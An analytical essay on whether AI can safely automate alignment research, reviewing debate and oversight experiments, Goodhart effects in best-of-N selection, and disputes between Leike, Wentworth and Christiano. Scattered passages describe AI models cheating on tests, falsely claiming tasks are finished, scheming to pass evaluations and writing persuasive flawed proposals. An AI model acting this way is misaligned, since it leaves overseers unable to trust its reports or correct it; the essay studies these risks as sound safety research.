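The early experiments on debate were mostly discouraging. In two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped, but debates between GPT-4 models did not.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported better results. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they had not read. Two models that had the text each argued for one of the answers over three rounds, using quotations that a simple program checked against the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, the "consultant", which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

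| Judges | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. In an earlier study, people who had read the story got at least 89 per cent right, so debate brought judges who had not read it close to that level. When the researchers set aside verdicts in which a human judge was less than 75 per cent confident, 65 per cent remained, and 94 per cent of those were correct. Leike wanted to trade recall for precision in this way.

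The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these questions. It also shows that optimising for approval is much riskier when nobody argues the other side.

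Khan and colleagues acknowledged that the judges lacked only information, which the debaters could give them by quotation. If the quotations had not been checked, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which tends to make them honest, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive models.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested whether debate also helps judges that are less capable than the debaters. Models judged nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Debate worked better than a single consultant on all of them. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not. On the other tasks, where the judge was weaker than the debaters, as people would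 be relative to a superhuman system, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

In one version, the model could choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When it debated an opponent, it convinced the judge of wrong answers less often, but the judge also rejected a few more right ones. Using debate as a training signal would therefore reinforce fewer of a model's mistakes.

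Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. Developers had mostly trained the judge models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, and nobody had trained the debaters by rewarding them for winning. Kenton and colleagues suggested training the judges and running the same comparisons with people as judges.

### People judging a model that is usually right

In these experiments, the consultant is wrong half the time, so trusting it blindly is no better than guessing. In practice, people will more likely be judging a model they believe is usually right, and will be tempted to trust it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people alone, and took this as a sign that simple forms of help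 already work.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers, and the model gets 85 per cent of those right and 60 per cent of the others. The model alone scores 70 per cent and the two together score 76 per cent, but the person has corrected the model only on questions they already knew the answer to. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The finding about conversations is weaker evidence, because people probably talk longer about questions they find difficult.

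Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told them it was right most but not all of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This did not make them more accurate overall, though it did on the questions the model got wrong. Since the model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, even a 10-point improvement on those would have raised overall accuracy by just 2.5 points.

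In the other experiment, people checked long answers from the model by searching the internet, and some also received the model's advice on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for Leike's plan, because researching a bad proposal may make a reviewer more willing to act on it.

These participants were not experts, and a trained alignment researcher might do better. But under the plan, researchers would also have to judge systems that know more than they do. Recchia and colleagues recommended comparing every oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer, and testing whether the method's benefit lasts as models improve.

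A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, as judging a proposal does, while teams gained in tasks that required creating something. The review covered many kinds of AI system and was not about evaluating alignment research, so it is only a reason to be cautious about assuming that a person and an assistant together make a better judge.

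### What the judges were judging

None of these experiments involved evaluating a research proposal. In nearly all of them, the researchers had an answer key, could run a test, or had planted flaws themselves.

| Experiment | Work or question | How the researchers knew what was right | Judges or supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries | The writer recorded the hidden flaw; otherwise raters' opinions | People |
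| McAleese and colleagues | Short programs | A contractor had inserted or already found the bug | People |
| Leike, test of code critics | Solutions to coding tasks | Tests run on the code | People |
| Leike, checkable solutions | Primary-school mathematics | Answer key | People and a small model |
| Burns and colleagues | Language questions and chess puzzles | Answer key | Small models |
| Burns and colleagues | Choices between ChatGPT responses | Human preferences | Small models |
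| Khan and colleagues | Questions about stories | Answer key | People and models |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine sets of questions | Answer key | Models |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Difficult questions with two possible answers | Answer key | People |

The tasks most like research proposals involve summaries and ChatGPT responses, whose quality is partly a matter of opinion. Raters comparing summaries often disagreed, and weak-to-strong training did worst on the ChatGPT responses.

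In his 2024 talk, Leike said that researchers often have no reliable labels for whether a piece of alignment research is good. In place of labels, he suggested using damaged answers, deliberate sabotage and, for some tasks, real outcomes. Researchers could damage a research proposal by removing a control experiment or altering a step in the argument, then test whether judges notice. This would measure how well judges find flaws that people already know how to plant, but it would not reveal a mistaken assumption shared by the judges, their assistants and the people planting the flaws.

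## Proposals chosen because they look good

Under Leike's plan, people would choose among a model's research proposals and then train the model on their choices. Both steps reward work that looks good to the people judging it. In the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that this also rewards work that fools them. He wrote that evaluation is "not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem".

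He was referring to Goodhart's law, the observation that when people optimise hard for a measure, it stops tracking what they want from it. If a government funds schools according to exam results, teachers can raise the results by drilling pupils on past papers, and the pupils may learn less. In Leike's plan, the measure is a reviewer's approval and the goal is research that works.

Leike accepted part of this. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he wrote that any proxy metric for alignment research can be over-optimised, and that the result will look compelling but be fundamentally flawed. He thought such metrics could still be useful for a while. The disagreement is therefore about how much good research people would get before a metric was over-optimised, and whether they would notice when it was.

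### Counting the convincing texts

Another participant in the 2022 discussion illustrated the objection with numbers. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> strings of 10,000 bits, each long enough for about 200 words. If 2<sup>200</sup> of these strings are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, then only one promising proposal in 2<sup>100</sup> is correct.

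One bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so getting from 2<sup>200</sup> texts to the 2<sup>100</sup> correct ones takes 100 bits. The reviewer can't supply them by choosing for appearance, because all 2<sup>200</sup> texts already look promising. The participant suggested that the writing process could supply them instead, because truthful people doing alignment research only ever produce a tiny fraction of the persuasive texts, and most of what they produce is correct. A system that followed the same process would have the same advantage.

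Someone asked whether all these texts would really survive a week's study by a top researcher such as Christiano. The participant replied that the number probably shrinks as people take longer, and offered some guesses:

| Scrutiny | Texts that still look correct | Correct texts among them |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement during training | 2<sup>300</sup> | 1 in 2<sup>200</sup> |
| Christiano, for a day | 2<sup>250</sup> | 1 in 2<sup>150</sup> |
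| Christiano, for a month | 2<sup>200</sup> | 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> |
| Christiano, for five years | 2<sup>150</sup> | 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they assume that people always find the truth eventually. In the last row there are still about a million billion wrong texts for every correct one.

Wentworth made the same argument without particular numbers. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, and some of those would also be good. He argued that among so many documents, each further complicated condition, such as being good, makes the number that remain exponentially smaller. He thought the argument changed little if the reviewer had help.

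Christiano answered that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. If it were decisive, almost everything people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The conclusion also doesn't depend on how clever the reviewer is, which he took as a sign that the argument leaves out what matters. He preferred to ask how well people could delegate the work to a human with no scruples. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing the work when the evaluation is short. But he expected good work to quickly become easier in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, though how quickly would depend on the kind of work.

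Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own thinking and trust the process, not only the result, whereas a reviewer of AI output can't observe the AI's thinking. People who explain their thinking well can give readers some of the same assurance, because a whole train of thought is harder for a human to fake than a conclusion. An AI system's reasoning might be so unlike a person's that inventing a readable version would be easier for it than reasoning that way from the start.

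Christiano and Wentworth ended by agreeing on where they differed. Christiano thought that whether delegating alignment work is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. He thought it was obviously wrong to say that evaluation has no advantage until it is almost perfect. Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth still thought they differed over how well people can evaluate. He guessed that Christiano's real intuition was stronger than the claim that verification is easier than generation, and that Christiano believed checking solutions is generally easy.

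The counting argument is weakest where it treats all promising texts as equally likely. A language model that has learned from human research will write some far more often than others. If one of its proposals in 1,000 is good, people need only about 10 bits of selection to reach even odds that a chosen proposal is good. A judge who accepts good proposals 8,000 times as often as bad ones supplies about 13. The argument therefore depends on how often the model writes something good before anyone selects, which the 2<sup>100</sup> figure doesn't measure.

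Training for approval can worsen that starting rate. One participant pointed out that the problem arises only if people train the model on their evaluations. A model that merely imitates existing alignment research would be no more misleading than that research is now, and could still speed up the work. But imitation doesn't aim to improve on the work it copies. If existing research is far from a solution, people have to select hard for something better, and the objection applies again. By Wentworth's count, going from a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem to certainty takes one bit of selection, while starting from one in a million takes about 20. He concluded that people should do more alignment research themselves first, so that less is left for AI to do.

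In the discussion, Leike strongly agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell AI-written proposals that look good from those that are good. Here he fell back on the weak version of his claim, which relies on AI assistance. Another participant supported him but said it was unclear how soon the assistance would itself run into Goodhart's problem. If an assistant learns to produce objections that reviewers find convincing, its training also rewards objections for looking good.

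### The best of 100 and the best of a million

Leike asked readers to imagine picking the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model, and then the best of a million. How much the larger pool improves the chosen idea depends on the evaluator's errors.

Suppose a judge gives each proposal a score equal to its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because the variances of quality and error add.

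The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9 above it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) give the formula for this average in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Its leading term for N draws is √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. Multiplying by 1.41, the standard deviation of the scores, gives an expected top score of 3.5 for 100 proposals and 6.9 for a million. On average half of each score is quality and half is error, so the winner's expected quality is 1.8 with 100 proposals and 3.4 with a million.

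On these assumptions Leike's idea works, since a sample 10,000 times as large nearly doubles the quality of the winner. But the judge's overestimate also nearly doubles, and anyone who relied on the scores alone would think the winner was twice as good as it is. A perfect judge would have found a proposal of quality 4.9 among the same million. A winner of quality 3.4 would rank behind roughly 300 of the others.

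A worse judge loses most of the benefit. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, quality accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores. The best of a million then scores about 15.4 but has a quality of only 1.5, lower than the better judge's pick from 100. If AI assistance halved the better judge's errors, to a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of a million would have a quality of about 4.35. Assisted evaluation could improve the result far more than extra proposals, provided the remaining errors behave in the same way.

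### When a few errors are very large

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so an extreme score needs high quality as well as a lucky error. If errors are heavy-tailed, large ones are much less rare. The most likely explanation for an extreme score is then one huge error, and the score is almost no evidence of quality.

For example, suppose that the judge's errors are normally distributed for 999 proposals in 1,000, but one in 1,000 misleads the judge by at least 10 points. One in 10,000 misleads the judge by at least 100 points, one in 100,000 by at least 1,000, and so on. The misleading proposals are on average as good as the others.

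| Number of proposals | Winner's quality, normal errors only | Winner's quality with the rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0 |

A set of 100 proposals has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that misleads the judge so badly. A million proposals include about 1,000 of them, and the winner is nearly always the one with the largest error, so it is no better than a proposal picked at random. The judge is still as accurate as before on the other 99.9 per cent of proposals, and a test on 100 of them would probably have found nothing wrong.

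In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for quality that has an upper and a lower limit. With independent normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the best possible as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, where large errors are more common than in the bell curve but their probability still falls exponentially, quality rises and then levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so if choosing among a moderate number of candidates does better than chance, adding candidates beyond some number lowers the winner's quality.

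The result also depends on how much proposals differ in quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a measure stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. This could support Leike's argument, because a few research ideas may be far more valuable than the rest. Selection would then keep finding those ideas as long as the judge's worst mistakes were less extreme than the best ideas.

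Selecting by an imperfect measure can still work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that overrates everything by the same amount. It still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the highest score is safe for any number of candidates. Independent normal errors also never make the winner worse, but Gui and colleagues show that normal errors can do so if they vary more among bad candidates than among good ones.

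Yano and colleagues study the same mechanism for answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose that right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few candidates, the higher average wins and the choice improves. With many, the most overrated wrong answer beats the best right one. Their formula puts the changeover at roughly

N = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

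If the averages differ by 1, the changeover happens at about 3,000 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and at about 7 when they differ by 0.5. Alignment proposals could plausibly fit this pattern, since a wrong proposal may be anything from obviously confused to very convincing.

Tests on real reward models have been more reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 candidate answers to each question, and found that failures of this kind were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also tested four reward models on 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. None did significantly worse with more candidates when it saw both the question and the answer, but one did when it saw only the answer. Its share of correct choices peaked with four candidates and was six percentage points lower with 256.

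These samples are far smaller than Leike's million, and winners from larger samples tend to have higher scores. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores. With a million, half of the winners have a score that fewer than one proposal in a million reaches. Gui and colleagues prove that no sample can show that selection is safe with more candidates than the sample contains. A judge's average accuracy doesn't establish that selection is safe either. In one of their simulations, selection failed even though the scores ranked pairs correctly 83 per cent of the time.

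They suggest measuring the quality of the highest-scoring candidates and limiting the number of candidates accordingly. This requires knowing which of those candidates were good, which people often don't know in alignment research. Yano and colleagues offer a rule that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers. If good alignment proposals are harder to follow than bad ones, and reviewers give them lower scores as a result, the rule would mistake the bad proposals for the good ones.

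### Choosing and training

Training on a judge's scores is a stronger form of selection than choosing by them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
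| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly. The rare answer C is the worst of the three but gets the highest score. With these figures, a single answer has an average acceptability of 0.74, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers raises the average to 0.81. Among 100 answers, C almost always appears, and the average falls to 0.47. A model trained on the score until it gives only the top-scoring answer will always give C.

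Choosing among candidates gives people some protection, since a small sample seldom contains the answers that exploit the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that when rewards have moderately heavy tails, choosing the best of n avoids the severe collapse that can occur in RLHF even when the training penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

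### Careless mistakes and deliberate flaws

The calculations so far treat a judge's errors as accidents, but those errors also depend on how the flaws got into the work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) discusses the evaluation of AI systems that are not working against people separately from the threat of systems that are.

A careless author makes mistakes regardless of what the reviewer will look for, so the number the reviewer catches gives a rough idea of how many remain. An author who wants to get bad work approved leaves out every flaw the reviewer would notice. A review that finds nothing therefore means either that the work is sound or that the author knew what the reviewer would catch.

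Training for approval can produce the same pattern in a system that doesn't intend to deceive anybody. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this training concentrates a system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that a system makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers recognise eight of them. If training removes those eight, the system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but reviewers catch none of the ones that remain, so their records would show no mistakes at all.

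Bowkis and colleagues also say that an AI system may make mistakes no person would, such as giving a test a file name from which the model under test can infer what the researchers are looking for. Reviewers who have learned to spot human mistakes may not think to check for this. AI systems also produce more work, so reviewers may have to hurry. Human researchers also want approval from colleagues, journals and funders, so the argument is about how much stronger that pressure is in AI training. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this difference, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

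Deliberate flaws are harder to account for. Leike cautioned that deceptive work may be much harder to judge and that nobody can safely run suspect code to test it. He thought deceptive work might still be easier to judge than to produce, but he left open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback.

If people judge a plan only on paper, they avoid the danger of carrying it out, but they don't learn from the results, and the system may know things about the consequences that they don't. If they judge by results, a capable system might learn to interfere with the measurements. Christiano compares such a system to an unscrupulous employee. Companies get good work from people they don't fully trust, but mostly on tasks where a bad result shows up in time for someone to fix it.

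### Persuading experts

The success of a persuasive but flawed proposal also depends on who reads it. Wen and colleagues measured how often a model misled hurried readers and students. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, the judges had not read the story being debated. Neither experiment tested specialists judging work in their own field with their usual amount of time.

The evidence about specialists is less direct. Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem convinced mathematicians for 11 years, although nobody had optimised it to convince them. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs, which Feldman and Karbasi reported in 2025, among the errors of recent language models. They also cite AI companies' published figures on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of cases by default, and OpenAI's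 GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases. These figures measure how often models present failure as success, but not how often an expert would believe them. An expert who knew that a task was impossible would not believe a claim to have finished it.

Christiano's distinction between short and long evaluations may matter more than expertise. The experiments with hurried judges fit his view that people are easier to fool when they have little time. None of those judges had a week and a well-informed critic, the conditions under which he expected honest work to become easier than deception. Leike's plan would need both kinds of evaluation. A long one is practical for a proposal that a company intends to act on, but training takes a great many judgements, and Leike expected people to rate suggested research directions on first impression. Training would therefore happen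 largely under the conditions where Christiano agreed that deception is easier.

People could also evaluate a random sample of these proposals at length and count how often this overturned their first impression. That would estimate how often the quick judgements are wrong, and a big enough sample might also include very large errors. The method works only if the long evaluation reaches the right answer, and in some parts of alignment research experts still disagree after years of argument.

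## Alignment research that no experiment settles

Conceptual work means definitions, arguments and strategies that no experiment or proof settles directly. Leike acknowledged that alignment researchers disagree about whether any given piece of it is progress. He later wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

Leike most doubted that evaluation is easier than generation in philosophy. Commenting on his December 2022 post, a reader asked whether alignment research would stall on philosophical questions that AI could not help with. Leike replied that evaluation in philosophy is "often much harder", and that he was not sure it was always easier than generation. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was persuasive and hard to refute, but found this much harder to imagine for a claim about mathematics or data.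 Still, he doubted that preventing the most serious misalignment would require solving many new philosophical problems. He expected models to pick up much of decision theory and game theory as they became more capable, and thought that questions about which beings deserve moral consideration could wait.

The reader answered that even a few unsolved problems could hold up the plan, such as how an AI should improve its own thinking and what it should do when its user's goals are confused. The reader feared that people would discover too late that AI had reached human level at everything except philosophy, or would be persuaded by bad arguments and never find out. One suggestion was to train models simultaneously on every kind of reasoning that alignment needs, so that any kind that lagged would show up early. This would reveal an obvious failure, but a model that had learned to write persuasive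 errors would seem to be doing well.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith, a philosopher, sorts research by how people judge it. In some research, they track a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In empirical science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments tend to expose wrong answers. Mathematicians can similarly check claims with proofs. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debates, where people keep disagreeing far more than in the sciences.

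Alignment research includes all of these. Researchers can count how often a model cheats on its tests, run experiments on what causes the cheating, and argue about what a much more capable model would do. Carlsmith thinks much of the field is ordinary empirical science, and that it has an advantage over neuroscience because researchers can read and change any part of the network they study.

Whether work is conceptual in his sense depends on what people can test at the time. Debate and recursive reward modeling were mostly conceptual proposals in 2018, and researchers began testing them experimentally once models were good enough. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could check. Formal methods are of limited help. A computer can check that a theorem about deception follows from a definition of deception, but people still have to argue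 about whether the definition captures what they mean.

Suppose an automated researcher submits two pieces of work. One is an interpretability method meant to find hidden behaviour in a model. To test it, the human team trains 20 models and tosses a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, they plant a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. The method then has to identify which models have a planted behaviour, without access to the results of the tosses. Guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score is strong evidence that the method detects these behaviours. A score of 12 is weak evidence, because guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The reviewer can draw either conclusion without understanding how the method works.

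A behaviour that arises by itself in training may look different inside the model from one that people planted, so the test leaves some doubt. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting behaviours in several ways, or by asking a rival team to hide them better.

The other piece of work is a ten-page argument that the company's next system will not scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while working against its developers. Its reasoning is that scheming requires goals that extend beyond the current task, and the next system won't have such goals because the company trains its systems only on short tasks, which don't reward them. Each step sounds reasonable, but a critic could reply, as Filan did to Leike, that a model may learn long-term goals from the people whose writing it imitates.

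Reviewers could look for long-term goals in existing models, find none, and still not know whether a more capable model would have them. Testing the more capable model would not settle the question either, since a model that schemes would try to pass the test. An AI assistant could supply more arguments on both sides, but the reviewers would still have to rely on their judgment, with no measured result to check it against.

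If the interpretability method reliably detected long-term goals, researchers could measure something they previously had to argue about. They would still need to argue that a method that works on planted goals also works on real ones. Carlsmith makes a similar point about safety cases, the documents in which developers explain why a system is safe. He considers them at least partly conceptual because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. He adds that this is also true of nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers know enough from experience to make reliable judgements about new designs.

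### What training can reach

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and the two pieces of work in the example differ on all five.

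| Property | Interpretability method, tested on planted behaviours | Argument that a future system will not scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, the coin tosses settle it | No |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, once the method has sorted the models | No, experts may need days and still disagree |
| People can check many answers at once | Yes | Only as many as there are expert readers |
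| The check closely tracks quality | Yes for planted behaviours, less certainly for others | It may track how convincing the argument is |
| People can rank the answers | Yes, by the number of models sorted correctly | Only by opinion |

Wei also points out that some proposals take far longer to check than to make. A diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to invent, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. The 20 models serve as an answer key, which the researchers could make only because they knew what they had planted.

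Wei's law is a rule of thumb. Wei's main evidence for it is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but he notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it were hard to check. *benchmarking real work* concludes that benchmarks overestimate what models can do in general, and reports from informal experience that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell sloppy work and claim to have finished when they have not. These problems occur mostly on tasks that are larger, more difficult or hard to check with a program.

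Developers can still train models on tasks that lack an objective answer, as they do with RLHF. But Wen and colleagues found that such training can raise human approval while leaving correctness almost unchanged. Training a model this way on conceptual research would change what it writes, but people might be unable to tell whether the research had improved.

### The ignorant client

A reviewer can score the interpretability method without understanding it because somebody else designed a good test. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) considers people who delegate the work without knowing what to test. He describes a comedy sketch, *The Expert*, in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that drawing them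 is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment over to AI would be in the client's position, and that making the AI a better expert would not help much.

Wentworth imagined somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually comes next. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. He expected real mistakes to be subtler, and added that trial and error can't fix a failure that nobody recognises.

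In the comments on Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument "proves way too much", since people constantly delegate work they couldn't do themselves. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, could not have designed an iPhone. Wentworth replied that delegation usually works because the person delegating could have done each part, is buying a standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where customers can't judge quality, experts often can. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but doctors have some idea of which treatments should work.

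Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought the deciding factor was whether a non-expert could recognise success. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and returned. Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because nobody then had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth ended up largely in agreement, since both thought alignment currently lacks such a test. Wentworth added that people get better at judging alignment work as they learn more about alignment.

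The exchange also covered a slow, buggy app that Wentworth's uncle had commissioned for his septic tank business. Simon Fischer pointed out that the uncle could notice these problems without being a programmer. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not tell in advance which developers were competent and could not afford to keep paying for complete apps until he found a good developer. Fischer regarded that as a practical problem that proved little in general. But a company that relies on a bad alignment method may not get another attempt.

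Like Leike, Steven Byrnes argued that such ignorance would doom human alignment research too. Wentworth answered that people who want to delegate the problem usually haven't tried to understand it deeply. Holden Karnofsky said this didn't describe him. He wanted people to do alignment research now, partly so they would be better able to automate it later. He thought that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability.

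Wentworth's advice was close to Karnofsky's. He recommended that anyone hoping to delegate alignment first become more expert in it, particularly in the difficult parts, and thought even incomplete knowledge would help. Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the post and criticised Wentworth for barely addressing the principle that checking is easier than generating. But she agreed that a reckless company might ask its own AI about alignment and then carry out the overconfident plan it suggested.

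### Garbage in, garbage out

An AI trained on people's judgements may learn their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised this problem in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He asked readers to imagine that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had wanted an honest AI to tell it whether its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. The foundation could train the AI only on its own material and judgements. Whenever it held an essay contest to find its mistakes, its judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation believed. Yudkowsky asked how training on those judges' approval could produce an AI with better opinions than theirs. Others replied that he had caricatured the forecast, since 2050 was the middle of a very wide range, but his question does not depend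 on this example.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), by Josh Clymer, who also wrote the post under discussion, offers an answer in which graders reward good methods of inquiry instead of conclusions they agree with. Developers would give AI agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would also train several agents in slightly different ways and have them debate any important decision. The graders would not need to know the right answers, as long as they could recognise when an agent was getting closer to them.

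Clymer also proposes that developers leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and check whether the agents forecast later events and make discoveries that people have made since. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Dalcy had suggested training an AI on what people knew before Claude Shannon founded information theory and checking whether it arrived at something equivalent. In both tests, graders can compare the work with what is now known instead of judging it unaided. But the tests favour discoveries whose value later became obvious, and conceptual alignment research has few of those.

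Clymer saw three weak points in his proposal. Good habits that agents learn on questions people can grade may not carry over to questions people can't. Graders' political and other biases will influence what they reward. An agent might also be seriously misaligned and only appear to seek the truth. He considered this the main danger and thought developers would have to solve it separately. He claimed only that the agents, even if biased, could reach better conclusions than people would without them.

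Critics thought Clymer had misunderstood the objection. By "slop" they meant work with subtle faults that is hard to distinguish from good work. One critic found that correcting a language model's mathematics or unusual algorithms took longer than doing the work from scratch, and expected that agents rewarded for careful reasoning would learn to write text that looked carefully reasoned. Clymer answered that agents that really tried to find their own mistakes would find as many as human researchers do, and that groups of people with mixed motives usually make progress in the end. The critic doubted this too, and thought most groups of people assigned to alignment would eventually drift into doing something else.

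A participant in the same discussion distinguished speeding up research from trusting AI to take it over. They suggested that agents that could do week-long machine learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might make safety work five to ten times as fast. Others replied that a real solution would require a deep understanding of intelligence and would not consist mostly of such tasks. Neither side had measurements to support its view, and what alignment needs is itself a conceptual question.

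### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may accept a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect is an ordinary person. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were clever enough to invent a perfect one for any crime.

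Judging how an AI produced its output could help where people can't judge the output itself. Carlsmith describes two main ways to do this. One is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't grade. The other is to examine the model's internals for signs that it is trying to do the task as its users intend. Both become unreliable if the model deliberately behaves well whenever researchers are gathering evidence, which is why he considers it so important to detect and prevent scheming.

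Carlsmith expects AI help to extend people's ability to judge outputs, but he doesn't know how far. A crowd of untrained online workers probably could not assess new work in string theory, even if they split it into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might be in a similar position with work by a superhuman AI. But an automated researcher at the level of top human experts would produce work closer to a colleague's, and he thinks people could evaluate that much more easily.

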